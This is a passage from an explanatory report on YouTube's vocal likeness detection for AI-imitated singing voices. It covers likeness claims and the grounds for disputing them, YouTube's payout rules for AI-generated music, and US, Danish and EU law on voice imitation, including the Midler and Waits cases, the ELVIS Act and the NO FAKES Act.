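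The uploader of the Eminem song would get an email about the claim and see it in YouTube Studio. The details page would name both Eminem and the claimant, perhaps a management company. PPC Land, which examined YouTube's documentation, reports that a likeness claim can block a video completely and that the uploader can only leave the claim in place or dispute it. With a Content ID claim, the uploader can also cut the claimed part or share the revenue. An uploader who would rather trim a short imitation than dispute a claim should probably do so during the complaint, if YouTube gives them the chance.

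Private and unlisted videos can also receive likeness claims. For example, a songwriter might make a demo in an AI version of a star's voice, to show the star how the song would sound, and share it through an unlisted link. That demo could get a claim even though only a few people were meant to hear it.

One video can also receive several claims. "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated both Drake and The Weeknd, so each could have filed one, and Drake's permission would not have resolved The Weeknd's claim.

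YouTube has not publicly said whether matches from the singing tool become likeness claims. I think they probably do once the artist requests removal, because YouTube's documentation of these claims already covered voices in August and Diab presented the tool as part of likeness detection. But his announcement doesn't mention claims, and the singing pilot YouTube described in July was part of Content ID, which has its own claims.

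It is also unclear when a block would begin. If YouTube reviews the request first, the song stays up until a reviewer agrees with the artist. If the block starts when the artist files, an artist who trusts a wrong match can immediately take down a song that does not simulate their voice. In its announcement, YouTube refers to what a "valid claim" may do, which suggests some review beforehand, but it does not explain who decides whether a claim is valid.

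### Effects on the uploader's channel

YouTube says that likeness claims do not lead to copyright or Community Guidelines strikes, which can eventually result in the loss of an account. It promises that even a valid claim "will not negatively impact your channel's overall standing, health, or features". The uploader would lose the use of only the video containing the imitation.

In its privacy guidelines, YouTube tells people not to upload another version of a video it has removed for a privacy violation, and says it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy. A single claim may therefore do an account no harm, while repeated violations could get it suspended. YouTube has not published how many violations lead to suspension, so anyone who keeps posting imitations of the same singer can't tell how great the risk to their account is.

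In the May guidelines, YouTube promised not to share a complainant's name with the uploader. Three months later, it announced that uploaders would see who had filed a likeness claim. The promise may still apply to complaints that don't become claims, or the new page may show a stage name or a company. A singer who performs anonymously has reason to check before filing.

### Four grounds for a dispute

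In the August announcement, YouTube also introduced four categories for disputing a likeness claim. It didn't say when they would become available, so they may not yet be available everywhere. Social Media Today expects that uses outside these categories will usually be restricted.

"Explicit Consent" covers documented, verified permission from the person whose voice it is. A producer who licensed an AI voice model directly from a singer could submit the contract. Someone who rented the voice from a website would have to show that the website had the singer's permission and could pass it on, which would be harder. A letter from the singer's label may not be enough, since YouTube asks for permission from the individual. In 2023, Grimes publicly and explicitly invited everyone to use her voice, but YouTube has not explained whether such an open offer counts as verified permission for a particular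 song.

A comic song would come under "Parody, Satire, or Public Interest", which covers transformative use of a likeness for comedic effect, critique or news. YouTube's wording doesn't require the joke to be about the person imitated, so an AI imitation of a solemn country star singing about losing a tax return could qualify. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the song is a joke or just an imitation with silly lyrics, and the uploader would have a stronger case if the song made fun of the star's habits. The same category should protect a critic who plays 30 seconds of the fake Eminem song to explain what is wrong with it, though the tool might well report the critic's video.

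The human tribute singer needs the category "Content Not Altered or Made with AI", which PPC Land describes as covering authentic, unedited recordings without synthetic modifications. Very few released vocals are unedited, so a strict reviewer could reject almost any studio recording. GeekRadar reports that YouTube's guidance for music partners doesn't count standard pitch correction on a few notes as generative AI, and the same rule would make sense here. YouTube has not specified what evidence it accepts. Tribute singers would be wise to keep the raw vocal takes, and preferably a video of the session, since the finished track isn't proof that a person sang it.

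The remaining category, "Claimed Content Doesn't Appear", is for wrong matches. A reviewer can often tell from two pictures that they show different people. A generated voice is harder to judge because it belongs to nobody, so the reviewer can only consider how closely it resembles the artist's. Suppose a teenager asks a song generator for "a sad female voice" and gets one that sounds like a star the teenager has never heard of. The prompt would show that the teenager didn't intend an imitation, but the star could still say the voice is recognisably hers. YouTube has not published how similar two voices must be for a likeness to "appear".

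A human singer who performs over an AI backing track could have trouble choosing a category. "Not Altered or Made with AI" is true only of the voice. "Doesn't Appear" is accurate, because the artist's voice is not in the song, but it omits the most important fact for the reviewer, that a person sang it. It is unclear whether an uploader can select both.

### Over-removal and automated appeals

The main worry about this process is that it will remove too much. *YouTube’s AI ‘Likeness Detection’ Tool and the Emerging Law of Digital Identity*, a law review article, argues that automated moderation discourages people from posting anything that might trigger it, even when the government has no part in the decision. It adds that creators have little legal recourse when a platform removes their work in good faith. In music, tribute acts could avoid the singers they resemble most, and comedians could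 avoid vocal impressions altogether.

The incentives also favour removal, because an artist who requests the removal of a human performance loses nothing if the request fails. YouTube threatens to suspend people who submit false information, but that threat is aimed at liars, and a singer can easily and honestly mistake a human soundalike for an AI-simulated voice.

YouTube responds that it does not grant every request, allows parody and satire, and does not let claims affect a channel's standing. The last point makes malicious claims less damaging, since a rival could not use them to build up strikes against a channel, but it does not make up for the time a video spends offline. For example, a tribute band whose Christmas single goes offline on 5 December gains little from winning its dispute in January.

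When it announced the dispute categories, YouTube did not say how long reviews would take, how many disputes succeed, or whether a person looks at every dispute, according to PPC Land. YouTube writes that an operations team reviews removal requests from the face tool, but it is unclear whether that team also handles disputes.

In November 2025, some creators reported that YouTube rejected their appeals within minutes, which left little time for a person to watch the video and consider the argument. YouTube said it reviewed appeals manually, but creators disputed this. These appeals predate the four likeness categories, so they are only indirect evidence of how YouTube will handle likeness disputes.

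An automated copyright claim can take down a musician's own recording, as happened in a case from October 2026. Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, had recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated loop videos, claimed to own it. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media. When a 404 Media reporter emailed Media Nov, the company dropped the claim within minutes, explaining that the video had received no views, although it had 125,000.

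A likeness claim should be harder to abuse in this way. If the singing tool keeps the face tool's identity check, Media Nov could not enroll as Shokin, and a likeness claim would not bring a strike. But the identity check doesn't protect uploaders from a real artist's mistaken claim. They would have to rely on the appeal, where YouTube failed Shokin twice.

### When the tool misses an imitation or YouTube refuses

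Artists can still report imitations of their voices manually, as they could before the singing tool existed. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube executive, told Axios in September 2025 that detection would "scale that protection". Artists who have not enrolled can make a likeness complaint only by reporting manually.

The form, YouTube's *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*, asks for the complainant's legal name, the video's URL and the times when the imitation occurs. Each form takes up to five items. The complainant has to explain how AI altered or generated their appearance or actions, and can link to supporting evidence. YouTube warns that it won't act if the complainant doesn't clearly identify themselves in the content. For a song, it would make sense to say which voice is the imitation, especially in a duet, and to link to a real recording for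 comparison.

If YouTube refuses a request, the artist has no appeal under its guidelines, which leave the final decision to the company. The artist can still complain under another rule, because each rule covers a different kind of violation.

| Route | When it fits | Who can use it | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy complaint | The upload contains a realistic AI imitation of the artist | The artist or a legal representative | YouTube removes or blocks the video, without a strike |
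| Copyright removal request | The upload copies a recording or a composition | The copyright owner or an authorised representative | YouTube removes the video and may add a strike |
| Impersonation report | The upload or channel pretends to have the artist's approval | Anyone who sees it | YouTube may remove the whole channel if it exists to impersonate |

An impersonation complaint is a promising way to challenge the fake Eminem song. As of August 2026, YouTube's *Impersonation policy* prohibited using an AI version of someone's voice to imply falsely that they own or authorise a channel's content. Fan channels have to identify themselves as such in their name or handle, so the disclaimer in the Eminem song's description would not meet that requirement. YouTube adds that disclosing AI is "not a free pass" to impersonate people. It also considers parody under this policy, and a channel called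 "AI Rap Parodies" that never pretended to be official would probably not break the rule.

A close relative of a dead singer can also file privacy complaints with YouTube by hand, but would have to find each imitation without the tool's help. If every route on YouTube fails, an artist or an heir can consider going to court.

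## What an AI vocal imitation can earn if it stays up

An AI vocal imitation that stays on YouTube can earn its uploader money from subscriptions and advertising. The payout rule YouTube announced alongside the voice tool excludes fully AI tracks from the subscription money, no matter whose voice they contain, so whether an imitation earns that money depends on how much of the track a person made.

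### The payout rule

According to Luminate's *How Music Streaming Services Are Managing AI Content*, YouTube Music has divided subscription money pro rata, so AI tracks used to earn as much per stream as human-made ones. Under this system, an artist with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the royalties, so each stream of an AI track slightly reduced what everyone else received.

Diab wrote that YouTube was "currently rolling out changes" to exclude fully AI tracks, but he gave no completion date. GeekRadar points out that the effect on individual royalty statements is also unclear. The rule refers to "tracks", and Diab did not say whether that includes songs people upload as ordinary videos, like the fake Eminem song.

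Fully AI-generated tracks can stay on YouTube and may earn advertising revenue. Houghton reports that they must follow the YouTube Partner Program's rules, which bar mass-produced, generic, repetitive or manipulative content. Someone who uploads 500 nearly identical generated piano pieces might therefore earn nothing, while one elaborate generated song could carry advertisements.

Tracks that people make with some help from AI remain eligible for both kinds of income. A stricter rule would have affected many working musicians. Houghton cites a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists said they used AI in their creative work.

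### How YouTube classifies a track

YouTube Music introduced three disclosure categories in October 2026, and GeekRadar describes the examples in YouTube's guidance for music partners:

- **Fully Gen AI** covers a finished track that came entirely from a generator, even if a person refined it over many prompts.
- **Partly Gen AI** covers, for example, an artist's own singing and playing over a generated string section.
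- **No Gen AI** covers recordings with only standard production help, such as pitch correction on a few notes or automated mastering, the final adjustment of a track's sound.

A music video with AI visuals also counts as partly generated, so viewers may see an AI disclosure on a song even when people performed all of the audio.

These examples leave a wide gap between the first two categories. If somebody generates a whole song and sings one harmony line over it, a person has performed part of the track, but most listeners would hardly call it human-made. If that one line makes the track only "partly" AI, uploaders could avoid the payout rule in a few minutes.

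Labels and distributors can declare the category in the data they deliver with a track, in a spreadsheet template or in YouTube Studio. YouTube also uses its own signals and can classify a track itself if they leave the field blank. It also uses digital watermarks, according to Constantin, though a watermark may not show that AI made the whole track, which matters for the payout.

The December rule gives uploaders a new reason to lie about using AI. On its help page about AI disclosure, YouTube promised that disclosing AI content would not affect a video's eligibility to earn money. That is hard to reconcile with the rule, at least for a fully AI track that would otherwise have earned subscription money. YouTube can remove content or suspend uploaders from the Partner Program if they consistently fail to disclose AI use, but it has to detect that use first.

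### What the listener label means

YouTube Music began labelling AI songs on 14 October 2026. The label appears on the player screen when a song is "created primarily using generative AI", according to Li (2026) in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*. YouTube gives the example of a song whose composition and vocals both came from a generative model. Listeners can tap the label for more information.

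McNeal's *Hate AI songs?* (2026) reported that the labels would also come to the main YouTube app. In October, YouTube had not set a date for this, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026). Citing TechCrunch, the magazine also reported that YouTube was developing a filter for listeners who want to avoid AI music.

The label is a poor guide to what a song earns. A labelled song may still qualify for subscription money if a person contributed part of it, because "primarily" AI is broader than "fully" AI. An AI vocal imitation may also have no label on YouTube Music, such as when a person wrote and performed the song and used AI only to change the voice. YouTube's general disclosure rules should still apply when someone uploads that song as a video, since they cover realistic content that makes a real person appear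 to do something they never did.

### Mistakes and appeals

YouTube has not published an error rate for its classification of music. If its software mistakes older human recordings for AI, as detectors in the MUSEBENCH test often did, a musician could lose their subscription income. However, YouTube can also use disclosures and watermarks to classify music.

Uploaders can correct most wrong labels by selecting "No" under "AI use" in YouTube Studio. They cannot change a label that YouTube added after a manual review, or one on content made with YouTube's own AI tools. The label is also permanent if the file contains C2PA metadata, a record of how the file was made or edited. YouTube's May 2026 announcement of automatic labels for photorealistic video limited this last exception to files whose metadata marked them as fully AI-generated.

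It is unclear whether correcting a label restores any royalties. It probably doesn't do so automatically, because then anyone could get around the payout rule by selecting "No". GeekRadar found no timeline for royalty appeals in the December announcement. A musician who uses a distributor would probably have to ask it to correct the declaration, and would be wise to keep project files and raw recordings as evidence.

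### Four cases

The table shows how the voice tool and the payout rule would treat four uploads, assuming that each uploader is eligible to earn money on YouTube and that nobody has a copyright claim on the song.

| Upload | Could the voice tool flag it? | Subscription money | Advertising money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI track in a generic voice | Only by mistake | No | Possible |
| Fully AI track imitating an enrolled artist | Yes | No | Possible while it stays up (inferred) |
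| Human-made song with the vocal converted into an enrolled artist's voice | Yes | Probably (inferred) | Possible while it stays up (inferred) |
| Human soundalike, no AI | Only by mistake | Yes | Possible |

The generic track earns no subscription money, even though it doesn't copy anyone's voice. Its uploader can still earn from advertising, and no singer has grounds to ask for its removal.

An imitation that is also fully AI-generated can be subject to both systems. If the artist leaves it up, the uploader may keep the advertising revenue, since the artist cannot yet claim it through the tool. YouTube might refuse to run ads on a deceptive imitation as "manipulative" content, but it has not said whether that term covers copying a voice.

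In the third case, the most awkward for YouTube, somebody writes a song, plays all the instruments, sings it and then converts the vocal into a star's voice. The examples GeekRadar relays don't include voice conversion. The closest is the singer with the generated strings, so the song most likely counts as partly AI and stays in the subscription pool. It would then be paid from the same pool as the star it imitates, while an anonymous generated song that imitates nobody would get nothing.

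The payout rule is meant to reward human work, while the voice tool handles consent. Under this rule, someone who wants to make money from a famous voice may earn more by performing the song and converting the vocal than by typing a prompt.

The new rule would exclude the fake Eminem song from subscription money if a generator produced the whole track, but the song might qualify if its maker rapped the words over their own beat and converted the vocal.

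A soundalike singer who uses no AI should be safe under both systems, but an error in either could cost them money. A false match could get the video blocked, which would stop all income from it. If YouTube wrongly classified the recording as fully AI, the singer would lose only the subscription share. YouTube has published nothing that connects the two procedures, so winning a dispute over the likeness claim might not correct the classification.

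### Fewer recommendations for low-quality AI music

Advertising revenue depends on views, so an imitation will also earn less if YouTube recommends it less often. Diab told Flynn that YouTube had been recommending low-quality AI music less often on YouTube and YouTube Music. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, had made curbing low-quality AI content a priority at the start of 2026.

This measure is mainly aimed at spam. Houghton reports that Diab told Billboard even fully AI songs could appear on YouTube Music's editorial playlists if they were creative new formats. A polished imitation of a star might therefore lose little exposure. The measure might not have affected the fake Eminem song much either, since it appeared near the top of search results and YouTube announced a change only to recommendations.

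### Why YouTube changed the payouts

Diab told the Financial Times that low-effort AI music "was pulling market share and money away from human artists", but also that the financial impact on artists so far was not significant. Both can be true if AI tracks had taken only small amounts so far, in which case YouTube acted mainly to prevent a larger loss later.

Deezer's figures support that reading. According to ROMBO Magazine, AI-generated tracks made up 44% of its new uploads in April 2026, or about 75,000 a day. But Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that AI songs accounted for less than 3% of streams, and Deezer judged most of those streams fraudulent. YouTube's figures may differ.

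Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that music industry executives lobbied YouTube for months to drop fully AI songs from subscription payouts and pushed Spotify to do the same. Under a pro rata system, the major labels stand to receive much of the money that AI tracks lose, because their artists account for a large part of all listening.

The total at stake is hard to calculate. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, but that figure combines advertising and subscriptions, and *The right side of history* (Cohen, 2026), by YouTube's global head of music, does not give the two amounts separately.

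Suppose, for illustration, that half of the $8 billion came from subscriptions and that fully AI tracks had 1% of the streams. Those tracks would have collected about $40 million in a year. If YouTube shared that money among the remaining tracks, an artist who used to get $10,000 from subscriptions would receive about $100 more. The artist is unlikely to notice that gain, but it would be larger if AI tracks would otherwise have taken a larger share of listening.

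### Rules at Tidal, Spotify and Deezer

Tidal has the strictest rule of the three. It will ban fully AI music from 9 December 2026, and it had already excluded such tracks from royalties. Deezer allows them but labels them, keeps them out of recommendations and withholds payment for fraudulent streams, according to Flynn. Spotify has restricted recommendations and labels AI-generated artists, and Fortune (2026) reports that artists who believe Spotify has mislabelled them can appeal. Spotify also pays no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, which it says limits what AI tracks can earn. In September 2025 it announced that it would allow vocal impersonation only with the imitated artist's permission. As written, that rule is stricter than YouTube's system, in which an imitation can stay up unless somebody objects. Flynn mentions no voice rule at Tidal or Deezer, and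 a human-made song with a converted vocal may fall outside Tidal's ban because it isn't fully AI.

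## What the law adds when YouTube's tool is not enough

When an artist gets an imitation removed through vocal likeness detection, YouTube is applying its own rules, which it can change. The removal applies only to YouTube, so the same song can stay on Spotify, and the artist gets no compensation for the time it was online. An artist who wants damages or a court order against the uploader needs a legal right.

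Singers can seldom use copyright against an AI imitation of their voice, because copyright doesn't cover a voice. In the United States, the main alternative is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law, so its strength varies by state.

### Midler, Waits and the right of publicity

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, established that this right can cover imitated singing. In the first, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the advertising agency Young & Rubicam had made 19 television commercials for Ford with popular songs of the 1970s. The agency wanted the original singers but could not get them for ten of the commercials, so it used soundalikes.

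Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard that the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had licensed the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture.

California's publicity statute didn't help Midler because it covered only the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court relied instead on judge-made common law and held that a seller commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice "in order to sell a product". It declined to hold that every imitation in advertising is unlawful, and sent the case back for trial. Midler won $400,000 in October 1989, according to the Jewish Women's Archive, although her claim against Ford had failed.

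The second case, *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), concerned a radio commercial for Doritos. Frito-Lay's agency was inspired by a Tom Waits song that parodies salesmanship, and hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's gravelly voice. The agency's producer was worried enough to record another version with a different singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's. Waits, who publicly refused to do commercials, heard the commercial while appearing on a radio programme.

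A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both. The court cancelled a further $100,000 for false endorsement because it duplicated the compensation already awarded.

The trial judge had told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was performing, and that merely being reminded of him was not enough. A high similarity score from YouTube's software would therefore prove little by itself. The comments from fans who took the fake Eminem song for a real release would be better evidence.

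Both cases involved human imitators because advertisers in the 1980s had no better way to fake a famous voice. The court's test doesn't seem to require a human imitator, so an advertiser that used singing voice conversion would probably be liable, as Frito-Lay was.

The focus on advertising is a bigger obstacle. The First Amendment protects a song, as a form of expression, more strongly than a commercial that uses the voice to sell something else. Eminem could argue that the song was itself the product, but neither case decided that question. A folk singer with 2,000 listeners would also struggle to show that their voice is widely known.

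There are few other precedents. The law firm McPherson LLP wrote that Midler's and Waits's were the only common-law voice cases in California until a state court ruled on another in 2001, and that nobody will ever cite that ruling.

These claims also work better against an uploader than against YouTube. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal rights. Courts elsewhere have disagreed.

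### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee law goes further than the two California cases. The state's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, amended a 1984 law passed largely to protect Elvis Presley's estate, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*. The old law covered a person's name and image but not their voice.

The new definition covers any sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation, as internetcases' *AI and voice clones* explains. An AI vocal imitation can meet that definition if people can tell whose voice it is.

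The Act also applies beyond advertising, unlike the old law. Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) describes a new right to sue anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public knowing that the person didn't authorise it. That could cover the fake Eminem song even though it advertised nothing. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* adds that an imitation could lead to liability even without commercial use.

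Artists can also sue the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. A website that offers a ready-made model of one star's voice fits this description much better than a general song generator. Either kind of violation is also a misdemeanour, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Courts can order a defendant to stop the unauthorised use, and artists can claim damages.

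Tennessee's law exempts news, comment, criticism, satire and parody, but Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* warns that its definition of voice may extend to human imitators such as cover bands. A tribute singer could therefore win a dispute on YouTube by proving they used no AI and still face a claim in Tennessee.

No court had issued an opinion on the Act by the end of its first year. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under it over a commercial with a tribute singer. Like Midler's case, this one concerns a human imitator in an advertisement, so it is unlikely to settle how the Act applies to an AI song on YouTube.

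### The federal NO FAKES Act

No federal law yet gives every American a right in their own voice. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended one because it found existing protection too narrow and inconsistent. The leading proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which has come before Congress four times in about three years, counting a 2023 draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

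Senators introduced the current version of the bill on 20 May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, and it reached the Senate calendar six days later. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its two lead sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported.

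The bill still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature. If it doesn't get them before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as the U.S. Congress published it in June, would give each person the right to authorise any "digital replica" of their voice or appearance. A replica must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person, so the definition excludes human soundalikes. The right would cover singing, rapping and speech, whether or not the person is famous.

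The right would also survive the singer's death, which matters because YouTube has published no enrolment rule for estates. Heirs would have the right for ten years and could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. To renew it, they would have to show that the voice was still in public use, which they could do by keeping the singer's recordings on sale.

The artist, or a record company with an exclusive contract, could sue an uploader who knew the replica was unauthorised. An individual uploader would owe the greater of $5,000 per work or the actual damages plus any profits. A disclaimer would be no defence, so calling the fake Eminem song a fan-made project would not have protected its uploader.

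### What YouTube would have to do

Under the bill, an artist's written notice to YouTube would have to identify the person imitated and the upload. YouTube would then have to remove the upload as soon as technically and practically feasible, and remove later uploads that matched its "digital fingerprint".

Like a Content ID fingerprint, this would find copies of the same fake song but not a new song in the same imitated voice. The bill creates no general duty to search for imitations, so YouTube's tool would still do more than the law required. Using the tool would not by itself make YouTube legally aware of a violation.

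A platform that ignored valid notices would owe $5,000 for each unauthorised display or copy, up to $750,000 per work, if it had made no good-faith effort to follow the rules. If each view counted as a display, 150 views would reach that limit. If the platform had made a good-faith effort, it would owe $25,000 per work, or the actual damages and profits if they were higher.

YouTube supported the previous version of the bill in April 2025. Its support makes sense, since it already removes some imitations on request and the bill would protect it from liability if it followed the procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that major technology firms, Hollywood and the record industry support the current version.

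### Objections based on free expression

The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, biography, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for uses that are "fleeting or negligible". The biographical exception doesn't cover a fake that gives the false impression of being an authentic recording.

Cruz objected that, even with these exceptions, the bill could cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

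Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and presented it as a tool against online scams. Her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* cites the bill's exceptions and a new procedure that lets uploaders contest a removal. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons argued that the bill was ready after hearings and revisions in committee.

The new procedure is an improvement, but it demands a lot of an ordinary uploader. A comedian who wanted a parody restored would have to sign a statement in front of a notary, give their address to the complainant and agree that a federal court could hear the case. After at least 14 days, YouTube could then restore the video, but it would not have to. Many people would probably give up on a video that earns them little.

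The bill discourages careless complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented the facts in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. A platform that reasonably believed an upload was not a replica would owe only actual damages if it was wrong. These rules would help a human tribute singer, but not against an artist who considered the matter carefully and made an honest mistake.

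On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about procedure. The exceptions protect most of the uses they worry about, but an uploader may have to do a lot of work to benefit from them, and the platform has a strong financial reason to remove an upload before checking whether an exception applies.

### Denmark and the European Union

In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding protection against deepfakes to the country's copyright law. Under the proposal, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Performing artists would get separate protection against imitations of their performances. An artist could demand removal and seek compensation under Denmark's ordinary rules. Parody and satire would be exempt. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death.

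The Danish law was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, but an artist should check its current status before relying on it. It would apply only in Denmark, so a platform could comply by blocking a song there and leaving it online elsewhere.

The European Union's AI Act gives artists less protection. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. If a work is evidently artistic or satirical, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

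The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission later proposed giving existing generators more time to add the marks. The disclosure duty doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it may not apply to a fan who posts one imitation for fun.

An artist can complain to a national authority about a missing disclosure, and the authority can fine those responsible. But Article 50 gives the artist no right to damages or to have the song removed, and an openly labelled imitation can comply with it.

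### What an artist could do about one imitation

The following example is general information, not legal advice. Suppose a well-known singer in Nashville finds a new song in an AI version of her voice on YouTube, Spotify and Bandcamp. She has enrolled in YouTube's tool, and the uploader has put her name in the title. She could proceed like this:

1. **Save the evidence first**, because the uploader may delete the song once she complains. She should keep the audio, the web addresses, the times when the voice occurs, and dated screenshots of the title, description, uploader's name and number of plays. Comments from people who thought she was singing are particularly useful. She should also keep a real recording for comparison and records of any lost work.
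2. **Find out whether the song copies anything.** If it contains part of her recording or someone else's composition, the copyright owner can send a notice to all three services. If everything is new, she should not claim copyright, because US law penalises knowingly false notices.
3. **Report it to each service under that service's rules.** On YouTube, she can file a likeness removal request. On Spotify, she can rely on the rule that vocal impersonation needs the artist's permission. Bandcamp prohibits using AI to impersonate other artists, besides its general ban on AI music.
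4. **Look for the distributor.** Songs usually reach Spotify through a distributor, which may have supplied other services too. If it agrees to withdraw the song, she doesn't have to chase every copy.
5. **Consult a lawyer** if the uploader keeps posting imitations, or if the song has cost her money. A demand letter may be enough. If she doesn't know who the uploader is, she can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the services to identify them.

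| Route | Where it applies | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness removal request | YouTube | Removal or blocking of the upload, but no damages |
| Impersonation complaint | Spotify or Bandcamp, separately | Removal from that service, but no damages |
| Copyright notice | All three, if the song copies protected material | Removal; damages require a lawsuit |
| Request to the distributor | Services the distributor supplied | Withdrawal of the song |
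| ELVIS Act lawsuit | Against the uploader, or the supplier of a tool made to copy her voice | A court order and damages |

The lawsuit is the only route in the table that could win her money for the imitation of her voice, but it is the slowest and most expensive. The uploader may live abroad or have no money. For a single song with a few thousand plays, she would probably do better to stop once the services have removed it. Suing makes more sense against a company that used her voice in an advertisement, because the company can afford to pay and the case would resemble the ones Midler and Waits won.
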